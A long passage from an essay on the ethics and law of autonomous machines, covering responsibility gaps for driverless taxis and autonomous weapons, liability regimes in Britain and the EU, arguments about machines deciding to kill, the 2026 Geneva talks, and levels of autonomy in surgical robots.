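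Simpson and Müller think the comparison with child soldiers supports the opposite conclusion. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is plainly responsible for the killings they carried out. Giving someone a dangerous tool is negligent if they are not competent to use it. Someone who lets a learner drive off alone cannot excuse themselves by pointing out that the learner was steering. Similarly, the less a company can trust its driverless taxi around road workers, the more clearly the company is at fault for sending it there.

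This works less well if the company had good reason to think the taxi competent. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, offers an answer for that case, based on a precise definition of control. A commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order such that:

- if the commander gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations;
- if the commander did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

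A commander who orders an autonomous weapon to patrol a region controls whether people there face the risk of bombing. The commander does not control whether the weapon bombs a particular column of soldiers, because in some similar situations it would bomb another target or none. Likewise, the manager who approved freeway service controlled whether driverless taxis would pass road workers at all, but not whether the taxi hit this worker.

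Himmelreich describes the outcome under the commander's control as "some target is bombed or no target is bombed". That covers everything that could happen after the weapon leaves, so controlling it means little more than deciding whether to send the weapon. That control is still enough to make someone responsible for taking a risk. A killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two prisoners at random cannot escape responsibility by saying that he did not pick the victim.

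Someone can be responsible in this sense without deserving blame. Himmelreich imagines the leader of a mountain rescue team who sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing that the attempt is dangerous. The climber and a ranger die. If the decision was reasonable, the leader has done nothing wrong, but still owes the families an explanation and perhaps an apology. The taxi company's manager would owe the worker's family at least as much. Sparrow could reply that a family whose relative died unjustly wants more than an explanation. That may be so, but human surgeons and pilots who make reasonable decisions sometimes leave families in the same position.

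### Can the robot take the blame?

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that present robots cannot deserve punishment. Sparrow argues that docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would not be punishment unless the robot could suffer in a way that people took seriously. But a robot that could suffer in that way would also have a moral claim on people, so an army would gain nothing morally by sending robots to die in place of soldiers.

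Some kinds of responsibility, however, don't require suffering. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, mentions a proposal by the philosopher Christian List to treat some AI systems like companies, which courts can fine even though they feel nothing. But a fine works on a company because the company has money that its managers want to keep. A self-driving taxi has neither money nor managers, so any fine would fall on its owner, whom the court could have fined directly.

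### Is there a gap, and would it be bad?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) argues that technology creates no such gap. Danaher summarizes the argument as a dilemma in which neither case leaves a gap. If investigators can trace a harm to a person, that person is responsible. If they can't, and the machine cannot deserve blame, then it is a mistake to demand a culprit, just as it would be after a lightning strike, even if the victim's family wants someone to blame.

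A driverless taxi differs from lightning because it replaces a person. Himmelreich's definition reflects this, since it counts something as a responsibility gap only if a human who did the same thing would have been responsible. A human driver who went through the cones would usually have been careless, so the switch to software removes someone the family could have blamed. But it is doubtful that this is a loss in itself. Suppose driverless taxis replaced three deaths caused by drunk drivers with one that nobody could have prevented. There would be one more death that was nobody's fault, but three fewer wrongful deaths and two fewer deaths overall.

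Kiener (2025) also rejects the gap, arguing that AI creates an abundance of responsibility. On this view, people can have to answer for a harm that wasn't their fault, so several people may owe the worker's family an answer. The practical difficulty is then to stop each of them from leaving the others to give it.

Danaher accepts that there are responsibility gaps but welcomes some of them. Some choices are tragic, meaning that every option violates a serious obligation. A doctor with time to save only one of two patients will wrong the other in some way, and may feel guilty for years. People sometimes cope by persuading themselves that the choice was easy, or by passing it to someone else, who then carries the burden. Passing the choice to a machine could spare everyone that burden, but only if people accept that nobody is fully responsible for the result.

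In the invented crash, the taxi could have spared both the worker and its passenger by staying in its lane. Its mistake served no competing obligation, so it was not tragic. Even in a real dilemma, such as a crash in which the car must hit one of two people, engineers may have decided beforehand what the car would do. Danaher's argument might comfort a doctor, but it does not excuse a company for a fault it should have fixed.

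### Four gaps instead of one

Much of this disagreement arises because "responsibility" has several meanings. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci separate four, each of which can go missing without the others:

| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | How it could be missing in the taxi crash |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for a wrong | Everyone took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | Being able to explain one's reasons and actions to others | Engineers cannot say why the software misread the cones |
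| Public accountability | Officials explaining their decisions to the public | The regulator relied on company data that outsiders cannot check |
| Active responsibility | Knowing one's duty to prevent harm, and being able and willing to do it | Each team assumed that another had tested for lane closures |

Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with culpability. Despite their critics' objections, a gap in culpability remains, but only for harms that occur even though a company has met a demanding standard of care. This gap is not unique to robots. It has long been difficult to blame anyone for what a large organisation does, because each person contributes only a little to the result. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands.

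The two accountability gaps are more serious for driverless cars now. A company can often reconstruct what a car's sensors detected, but that may not explain why a neural network treated a row of cones as an open lane. When Tesla removes the account of what happened from its crash reports, the public cannot judge whether the regulator is doing its job. A law requiring disclosure could close most of this second gap.

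The gap in active responsibility arises before anyone is hurt. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a technology manager who sincerely believes that preventing harm from a product is somebody else's job. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) says military leaders may be similarly tempted to treat a computer's confidence scores as "moral insulation" from the people they kill. Its remedy is to insist that commanders remain responsible, without banning military AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci prefer to design whole systems for meaningful human control, so that a machine's behaviour responds to human reasons and investigators can trace it to people who understand it.

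### Compensation without blame

If a company's driverless car kills a worker, the worker's family may need money whether or not anyone deserves blame. Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm, and legislators can impose it without fault. In an ordinary negligence claim, the family would have to prove that someone was careless, which is difficult when most of the evidence is inside the company's software. Under strict liability, the company or its insurer would pay because the car caused the death, even if everyone was careful. Under product liability, the family would have to prove that the car was defective, but not that anyone was careless in making it.

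Britain has chosen a form of strict liability for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a system for authorising these cars. They must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and a company, typically the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible to the government for how each authorised car drives. A person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. The Act also makes it a crime for the company to withhold important safety information, with heavier penalties in some cases where someone dies.

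The Act became law in May 2024, but as of December 2026 the full system is not yet running. In 2025 the government aimed to launch it in the second half of 2027, and planned to permit pilot taxi and bus services from spring 2026.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive has been in force since December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers only products that reach the market after that date, so older cars remain under the 1985 rules. The directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects caused by updates they control. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect, or a link between defect and injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the claim is probably true.

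The worker's family would find the British system easier to use, because they would only have to show that the taxi caused the death while driving itself. Under the EU directive they would have to prove a defect, and the company could argue that a car which kills fewer road workers than human drivers do is as safe as anyone is entitled to expect. A court might well answer that people are entitled to expect a car not to drive through cones. The company could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that member states may restrict. This defence is close to Matthias's point about unpredictable machines, but it would seldom succeed if a test with fallen cones would have revealed the fault. In some countries, including Germany, the family could also use laws that make a vehicle's keeper strictly liable for injuries it causes.

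Strict liability can therefore close the gap in compensation, and it gives companies a financial reason to prevent crashes. But a rich company may treat the payments as a running cost, and an insurer can pay a family without anyone explaining what went wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against relying on liability law alone for reasons like these. Liability law also does much less for victims of war, because civilians bombed by a foreign army can rarely sue it or the maker of its weapons. This is one reason Sparrow's argument is stronger for weapons than for taxis.

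### The moral crumple zone

Putting a person in charge of the robot can place blame on the wrong person, even though it seems to close the responsibility gap. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a moral crumple zone. The front of a car crumples to absorb the force of a crash. Similarly, the human in an automated system may bear "the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the whole system fails, Elish writes in a passage quoted by The Straits Times.

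Suppose the car in the invented crash had been a Level 2 car with a driver watching the road. It has driven well for an hour when the cones come into view, and the driver has about three seconds to realise that it will not stop. In Volvo's test-track experiment, some drivers failed to react in time even with their eyes on the obstacle. The police would begin with the driver, because the driver is still legally in charge. But the manufacturer chose a design that depends on drivers reacting in time, and it may know much better than any customer how often they fail to do so.

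The argument from responsibility also counts against partial automation. Sparrow rejects autonomous weapons partly because armies would punish officers for decisions the officers did not control. A driver using Level 2 automation is often in much the same position, though they formally have slightly more control. Full autonomy is fairer in this respect, because blaming a sleeping passenger is implausible and attention turns to the company. Britain's immunity for the person in the driver's seat has the same effect.

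Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much influence such a person really has. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to calculate how much of the variation in outcomes depends on the human and not on the machine. In simplified form:

human share = uncertainty about the outcome, given what the machine did ÷ total uncertainty about the outcome

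Suppose a weapon recommends firing in half of all cases, and an officer follows 98% of its recommendations to fire and 98% of its recommendations to hold. Knowing the recommendation reduces uncertainty about whether the weapon will fire from 1 bit to 0.14 bits, so the officer's share of responsibility is about 14%. An officer who followed every recommendation would have a share of zero. Douer and Meyer find that the human share is often low even when people have major tasks, and conclude that a policy of keeping a human in the loop can be misleading.

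A person who had little influence on the outcome may still be to blame. An officer who approves everything without looking has no influence because of their own negligence, like a lifeguard who sleeps through a drowning. Responsibility depends on how much influence the person could have had with reasonable effort. The safety driver in Uber's fatal crash had a real chance to prevent it, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, which had relied on her attention.

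Even when a car has no driver, a remote assistant can become a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having little control over it. In Austin, a Waymo passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. If a child had been hurt, the assistant would have been easy to blame. A fair investigation would also have examined what the assistant could see, how long they had to answer, and why the car relied on a single answer.

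If the public wants a named person to answer for a robot, a senior executive is usually a better choice than the nearest employee. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone of high enough rank could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does, which they call "blank check" responsibility. The promise would not make an executive guilty of a crash that nobody could have foreseen, and a court should not treat it as if it did. But the executive would have agreed to the terms and, unlike a safety driver with three seconds to react, could have kept the self-driving cars off the freeway until they were ready.

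## May a machine decide to kill?

Many critics of autonomous weapons hold that only a being with moral understanding may decide to kill a person. They would object however accurate the weapon was, and even if a general promised to answer for everything it did. Their view is most plausible in war because a weapon, unlike a driverless taxi, kills when it works as intended.

### What makes a weapon autonomous?

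The best-known definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what an operator has selected. The operator may select a single vehicle or a specific group, such as one formation of tanks, but "any tank of this model" is too general to count as a selection.

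The International Committee of the Red Cross uses a similar definition, although the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that diplomats have not agreed on one. According to Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟*, the committee adds that whoever launches such a weapon may know the type of target but not whom the weapon will hit or when.

| Weapon | What selects the particular target | Class under the US directive |
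|---|---|---|
| Drone flown by a pilot | The pilot, through the drone's camera | Not autonomous |
| Homing missile | The person who fires it | Semi-autonomous |
| Ship-defence system in automatic mode | The system, while a person watches and can stop it | Autonomous, operator-supervised |
| Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches an area for enemy radars | The drone, in one of its settings | Autonomous |
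| Mine | Nothing, since it explodes under whatever sets it off | Excluded |

The ship's system has a person on the loop, so it is an autonomous weapon but not a fully autonomous robot. Some missiles are also hard to classify. A "fire and forget" missile may start searching for its target only after launch, then home in on whatever it detects. The directive still treats it as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view. So whether the missile in effect picks its own target depends partly on how carefully the crew fires it.

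*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should also cover command software. If a program selects a target and sends a simple drone to hit it, anyone who inspects only the drone will miss the decision to kill.

### Can anyone write moral judgement down as rules?

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published two arguments in 2015 that they meant to hold even if engineers kept improving the machines. One starts from the kind of judgement that war requires. The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and no formula converts a bridge into a number of lives. The argument runs roughly as follows:

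1. Deciding rightly whom to kill in war takes moral judgement.
2. Nobody can write moral judgement down as a complete set of rules.
3. A computer can only follow rules.
4. So nobody should trust a computer to decide whom to kill.

Philosophers of very different schools accept, in some form, the premise that moral judgement can't be reduced to rules. John Stuart Mill, for example, thought that every rule of conduct needs exceptions. The premise that computers can only follow rules is much weaker. Engineers now train software on examples, and nobody writes down the rules it ends up with. Driving also takes judgement that nobody has managed to write down, yet Waymo's cars drive well on city streets. Someone could reply that a trained network is still one very long rule. But Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would then have to show why no calculation, however long, could match human moral judgement.

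The philosopher Erich Riesen gives a different answer in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022). He thinks a weapon doesn't need moral judgement of its own and only has to carry out judgements that people made beforehand, such as what counts as surrender and how much harm to civilians is acceptable. He also thinks only tests can show whether it does this reliably. His argument is persuasive for situations that people foresaw, but less so when a frightened conscript tries to surrender in a way that nobody thought of.

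### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's other argument assumes that a machine could decide as well as any soldier. They imagine a sociopath in uniform who obeys every law of war but is completely unmoved by the people he kills. Another soldier joins up out of racial hatred, and also attacks only legitimate targets. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to war, although neither breaks a rule. From this unease they argue:

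1. There is a serious moral reason not to give the job of killing to someone who will not act for the right reasons, even if every killing is lawful.
2. A machine cannot act for reasons at all, because it has no attitudes about what counts as a reason.
3. So there is a serious moral reason not to let machines decide whom to kill.

They do not call for an absolute ban. They accept that if autonomous weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers, this benefit could outweigh the objection.

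Real soldiers sometimes kill out of anger or hatred. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) argues that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons is better than troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. This answers the example of the racist soldier better than that of the sociopath, who, like the weapon, has no bad motive.

Riesen rejects the comparison with soldiers. In his view, an autonomous weapon extends the agency of the people who design and launch it and is not itself a moral agent. If so, the reasons that matter are the commander's. A commander who sends a weapon against tanks in one valley for one hour has reasons for those particular attacks, but one who releases it over a province for a month, to attack anyone it classifies as a fighter, has no reason for killing most of its victims beyond a general wish to win. So Riesen's reply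 works well only for weapons with narrow limits on place, time and target.

### Would the same argument forbid driverless cars?

A driverless car whose brakes fail may have to hit one of two people, and whichever it hits, it will not act for moral reasons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser admit that any sound objection to autonomous weapons may also count against peaceful machines, though they hope theirs does not. They point out that the advantage of driverless cars is that they avoid factual and practical mistakes, such as failing to see a cyclist. Few car trips involve a choice about whom to harm, whereas a weapon that selects targets makes that choice every time it attacks.

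This is only a difference of degree. A car that moves over to give a cyclist more room also moves closer to oncoming traffic, so its software regularly trades one person's safety against another's. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser can still approve of driverless cars, because the lives saved may outweigh the objection. But then they must also approve of an autonomous weapon that spares enough civilians. Their argument sets a higher standard for such weapons but doesn't rule them out.

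### Respect for the person killed

Other critics start from the victim. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), Peter Asaro compares the decision to kill with a trial. People accused of a crime are entitled to have a human being consider their case, and an automatic procedure would wrong them even if it always reached the correct verdict. Sparrow, whose argument about responsibility also concerned weapons, added an argument about respect in *Robots and Respect* (2016). The shared idea is roughly this:

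1. Killing a person, even an enemy in war, is wrong unless it respects that person's humanity.
2. Respect requires that a human being decide to kill that person.
3. When a weapon selects its own target, no human being has made that decision.
4. So killing with such a weapon is wrong, even if the target is a legitimate one.

The objection to letting machines decide to kill would remain even if they became more accurate. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, calls giving them that decision "a moral red line that we cannot cross" in KPBS's *Killer robots: U.N. talks fall short of hopes for legally binding rules* (2026).

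One reply is that shells and mines can't respect anyone either. An artillery crew fires at a point on a map and may never learn who was there. A mine kills whoever steps on it, perhaps years after a soldier laid it. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, concede that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter whether a person or a machine does the killing. They argue that soldiers have something like a contract. Each soldier who joins the fight gives up the right not to be attacked, but only to other human combatants, who can understand the value of a life and cannot pass that permission on to a robot.

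It is doubtful that soldiers, especially conscripts, agree to any such terms. If they do, they have an interest in terms that make their own deaths less likely. A robot that accepted surrender more reliably than a frightened soldier might reduce that risk.

Mines are a harder case for the critics. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that a mine able to tell soldiers from children would face an objection that an ordinary mine does not, because only the discriminating mine chooses whom to kill. They think that sparing the children might outweigh this objection. Even so, it is hard to believe that using the ordinary mine would show people more respect.

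Sparrow anticipated part of this difficulty. He writes that the strongest form of the argument requires the robot itself to be the killer. If the robot is only a tool people use to kill, whether using it shows disrespect depends on convention. He still believes that an objection based on convention is enough to justify a ban. Such conventions do matter. Dumping enemy dead in a rubbish pit is an outrage even though the dead feel nothing. But people can change conventions, and a convention is a weak reason to reject a weapon that would leave more civilians alive.

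The argument is more convincing when someone's status is in doubt. A fighter who drops his rifle and surrenders becomes a protected person within seconds, and recognising the surrender may require understanding a gesture in context. Yet nobody can surrender to a bomb dropped from a plane either. An autonomous weapon might be an improvement if it replaced the bomb, but could be much worse if it replaced a soldier at a checkpoint.

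### Would autonomous weapons make war easier?

A third objection concerns the number of wars. A United Nations resolution of 2024 named an arms race and a lower threshold for conflict among the concerns about these weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). The argument has these steps:

1. Governments hesitate to start wars partly because their own soldiers may die.
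2. Autonomous weapons allow them to fight with fewer soldiers at risk.
3. So governments will start more wars.
4. The weapons are cheap enough to spread to armed groups and criminals, who will start more violence of their own.
5. This extra violence will do more harm than the weapons prevent.

Riesen replies that the same could be said of any equipment that protects soldiers, including the drones that armies already fly by remote control. He wants evidence that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for war more than earlier inventions did. This is fair, and critics have little evidence about how leaders would behave. Cheap weapons could also help a small country resist a large one, which might prevent some invasions.

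But removing the operator does matter in one respect, because far fewer people could then carry out a large attack. CSIS reports that a typical strike by a small piloted drone in Ukraine takes three to six people. A thousand such strikes at once would need 3,000 to 6,000 trained people, which only an army can supply. If the drones found their own targets, a few dozen people might be enough. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, told KPBS that individuals and criminal groups can already buy or build some autonomous weapons. The argument's step about spread is therefore better supported than its step about governments, and a ban that only governments obeyed would do little to stop that spread.

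### Arkin's robot without fear

Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who made the case for autonomy in bomb disposal and tunnels, believes that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until there is no doubt that a person is hostile. It does not panic or take revenge for a dead friend. It can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can, and could report crimes by the soldiers beside it. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* explains that Arkin requires robots only to do better than the average human soldier, not to be morally perfect.

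Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a 2006 survey by US Army medical staff in Iraq. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted to mistreating non-combatants, which included needlessly damaging property and hitting or kicking people. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to admit it, which supports his view that emotion is part of the problem.

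Arkin also designed an "ethical governor", a program that restrains a robot's fire. Another part of the robot proposes an attack, and the governor checks it against a list of constraints taken from the laws of war and the mission's orders. It blocks the attack if any constraint prohibits it or if no order requires it. If the attack passes, the governor looks for the weapon and firing position that would do the least harm to civilians. The hard part is giving the governor accurate information, because a rule against shooting people who have surrendered is useless if the sensors mistake raised hands for a threat. Arkin's group demonstrated the program in simulation. He has supported a moratorium until robots can meet his standard.

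The survey's evidence that soldiers often behave badly does not show that robots would behave well. Soldiers on the battlefield are also the wrong comparison for some purposes. A drone pilot hundreds of kilometres away has no reason to shoot out of fear, though the pilot may still be angry or tired. Remotely piloted weapons therefore offer part of the advantage Arkin sees in robots without removing the human. Robots without emotions would also lack mercy as well as rage. Some soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd because they cannot bear to, so a government that wanted a massacre would prefer a weapon that never refused.

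### Riesen's moral case

Riesen argues that armies have strong reasons to develop autonomous weapons even if these turn out to be no more lawful than drones flown by people. He builds on a principle that Strawser used in 2010 to defend remotely piloted aircraft, that a state should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk of death. Riesen extends it:

1. In a just war, a state should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary lethal, psychological or moral risk.
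2. Moral risk is the risk of becoming blameworthy, for example by killing a civilian.
3. Autonomous weapons that obeyed the laws of war as well as piloted drones would reduce all of these risks, and nothing else could reduce them as far.
4. So states have strong reasons to develop such weapons and, if they work, to use them.

Because drone pilots are already safe from enemy fire, much of the argument for autonomous weapons concerns guilt and trauma. Riesen imagines a strike that will kill three terrorists and three civilians, which either one commander or a panel of 11 people could approve. He prefers the panel, even if both would make the same wrong decision, because guilt becomes disproportionately worse as more of it falls on one person. If the harm grows with the square of the guilt, a commander who bears 11 units of guilt suffers 121 units of harm, while 11 people who bear one unit each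 suffer a total of 11. An autonomous weapon would similarly spread guilt among designers, testers and officials.

Sharing guilt may also make people less careful. A tester who expects a small fraction of the blame has less reason to insist on another month of tests. Riesen answers that this might make a human pilot careless but cannot change how a machine behaves. That is true after launch, but people determine how well the machine works and where to send it. Sharing the guilt more widely also does not lessen the harm to the civilians who are killed.

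His other argument is that robots can spare enemies and bystanders. Because losing a robot costs only money, an army can order it to hold its fire or use non-lethal force where a soldier would have to shoot. The engineer John Canning proposed weapons that destroy a fighter's rifle and spare the fighter. A civilian who carries a gun for protection would then lose the gun instead of being shot. Riesen admits that this applies equally to robots under remote control. The argument therefore supports sending machines into danger, but not removing the person who controls them.

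### What evidence would settle Arkin's claim?

Someone would have to study weapons roughly as the IIHS studied Waymo, but count unlawful or mistaken attacks per opportunity to attack instead of crashes per mile. The study would need separate figures for soldiers on the ground and remote pilots. Investigators would also need access to the places that were hit, which an army at war seldom gives.

Tests could partly answer this question. Actors could pretend to surrender, lie still as if wounded, or carry tools that look like rifles. If a weapon passed 300 such tests without a mistake, its error rate in that kind of test would probably be below 1%, by the same calculation used for Waymo's first 50 million miles. But the figure would hold only until an enemy learned what fools the sensors. The Department of Defense requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt, but no army appears to have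 published a comparison of such weapons with human soldiers, so Arkin's claim remains a reasonable hope about future machines.

### Jamming and the push towards autonomy

Drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, according to CSIS. *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, attributes about 70% of Russian casualties to them. These figures cover all drones, most of which still need a human pilot.

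The main weakness of remotely piloted drones is the radio link to the pilot. A jammer drowns out the pilot's signal with noise on the same frequencies, and it has the advantage during an attack because the drone is then closer to the jammer than to the pilot. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 200 metres from it, the noise reaches the drone (10,000 ÷ 200)², or 2,500, times as strongly as the pilot's commands. Hills and the curve of the Earth can also block the link.

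A drone that can fly without a link to its pilot keeps working when the link is jammed. This gives armies a strong reason to add autonomy, but it doesn't always require them to let the machine select its victims. Some drones in Ukraine trail a thin optical cable, which jammers can't affect, though the cable limits their range. In others, the pilot picks a target on the screen and software steers the last stretch. A drone of this second kind is only semi-autonomous under the American definition. Jamming forces an army to let the machine select the target only if the drone loses contact before anyone has seen the target.

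Accounts differ on whether armies have taken that step. Activists believe drones that can strike independently have been used in a few places, but not widely, the Associated Press reported in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. CSIS is inconsistent, because it says that Russia already fields fully autonomous systems but also that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything by itself. It calls Russia's V2U the closest. Outsiders cannot easily check, because video of a strike looks the same whether a pilot or a program picked the target.

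Software also selects targets for people to approve. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cites reports that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, helped to organise 1,000 American attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds. Early in the war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school, reportedly because old data labelled it a military site. Human approval does not protect anyone if the person approving lacks the time or information to find such an error. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026).

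The United States is preparing to use many more of these machines. A new headquarters for the military's scattered drone programmes should begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### What American policy requires

Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and a commander who approves a mission and its limits may satisfy the directive without seeing any of the targets. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected the common mistake of thinking that the 2012 edition required a human in the loop, and the 2023 edition added no such requirement. A defence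 official later told NOTUS, however, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

The directive relies mainly on review. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before any unit receives it. They must check, among other things, that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, will break off or ask for instructions. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles are exempt. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

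On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The new edition had not appeared by late September, so the 2023 text was still in force, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, which relays a Washington Post report. A bill that a Senate committee approved would make the directive's requirement of human judgement more specific. Operators would need a way to supervise and stop a weapon, and the weapon would have to record how it selected its targets, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes.

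### The Geneva decision

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that decide by consensus. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* reports that in early September 2026, American and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards from a draft text, including requirements that weapons be predictable and reliable and that a person check certain targets picked by AI before a strike. Even so, a record number of states supported negotiating binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

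Brazil, Austria and five other countries then proposed to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. About 100 countries favoured binding rules, Al Bayan reports, citing Reuters. The United States, Russia and Israel objected that the existing laws of war were enough. The United States proposed spending five years discussing optional guidelines instead, according to KPBS.

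On 21 November the members agreed, as a compromise, to spend 2027 and 2028 drafting rules and to decide afterwards whether the rules will be binding. The mandate is to "develop" a text because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The members did not agree in advance to ban any type of weapon.

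The Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can predict. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the targets, area and duration of each use, and require a way to switch the weapon off. These rules would permit most missile defences and much of what Riesen wants for attacks on equipment, but not Arkin's robot soldier.

Any single member can block such a text in 2028. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calling the November decision a "significant achievement," though she acknowledged that others might view it less favorably. Some observers want willing states to negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines. Such a treaty wouldn't need the consent of the major military powers, but it wouldn't bind them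 if they stayed out, as the United States, Russia and China have with the mine ban.

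## Should robots operate on patients or care for people without staff?

A surgical robot, like a weapon, injures people on purpose, but for the patient's benefit and normally with their consent. Surgeons control nearly all the robots now in operating theatres, so the evidence for removing the surgeon comes from experiments on animals and their organs. Care robots raise a further problem because human carers also provide company.

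### Six levels of surgical autonomy

Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed a scale for medical robots modelled on the one for cars:

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Copies the surgeon's hand movements, sometimes on a smaller scale | Controls every movement |
| 1: assistance | Guides or restrains the instrument | Stays in continuous control |
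| 2: task autonomy | Carries out one task, such as a row of stitches | Chooses where the stitches go, watches and intervenes |
| 3: conditional autonomy | Proposes strategies and carries one out | Chooses or approves the strategy |
| 4: high autonomy | Makes medical decisions and operates, like a trainee surgeon | Supervises |
| 5: full autonomy | Performs the whole operation | Nothing |

Autonomy levels mean different things for cars and surgical robots. A Level 4 car needs nobody to watch it, but a Level 4 surgical robot works under a qualified doctor, so in surgery only Level 5 is fully autonomous. Yang and colleagues add that Level 5 could mean a robot able to do everything a general surgeon does, which in 2017 they called science fiction. This confuses how independent a robot is with how many operations it can perform. A robot that could only remove gallbladders, but did so without a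 surgeon, would be fully autonomous within a narrow operating domain. A hospital might want one long before anyone could build a complete robotic surgeon.

Robots now in use are far from operating on patients or caring for people without staff. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) sorts the surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023 on a similar scale. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, 86% of FDA-cleared surgical robots are at Level 1 and 6% are at Level 3. Level 1 here includes the widely used da Vinci robot, which a surgeon steers from a console and which Yang and colleagues would probably put at Level 0.

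A Level 5 robot that diagnosed and operated on patients would also not fit under a single regulator, because it would be a medical device that practices medicine. The FDA approves medical devices but leaves the practice of medicine to the profession. Yang and colleagues suggest that the FDA could certify the robot and medical bodies could license it, as they license human surgeons.

### A robot that clips and cuts

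The best-known experiment in autonomous surgery is Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*. They worked on gallbladder removal, which American surgeons perform about 700,000 times a year. Their robot did one stage of it, closing the duct and artery that lead to the gallbladder with clips and then cutting them. The software has two parts, a planner and a controller, which work together as follows:

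1. The planner produces an instruction in words for the next task.
2. It also produces a correction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a signal that shows whether the correction is needed.
3. The controller receives either the instruction or the correction, never both, and turns it into movements of the robot's arms.
4. The cycle repeats, so the planner can respond to whatever the arms have just done.

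Both parts learned from examples. The researchers recorded about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset with matching figures, contains about 20 hours of recordings and divides the stage into 17 tasks. In some demonstrations the researchers made deliberate mistakes, such as missing a grasp, and then showed the robot how to recover.

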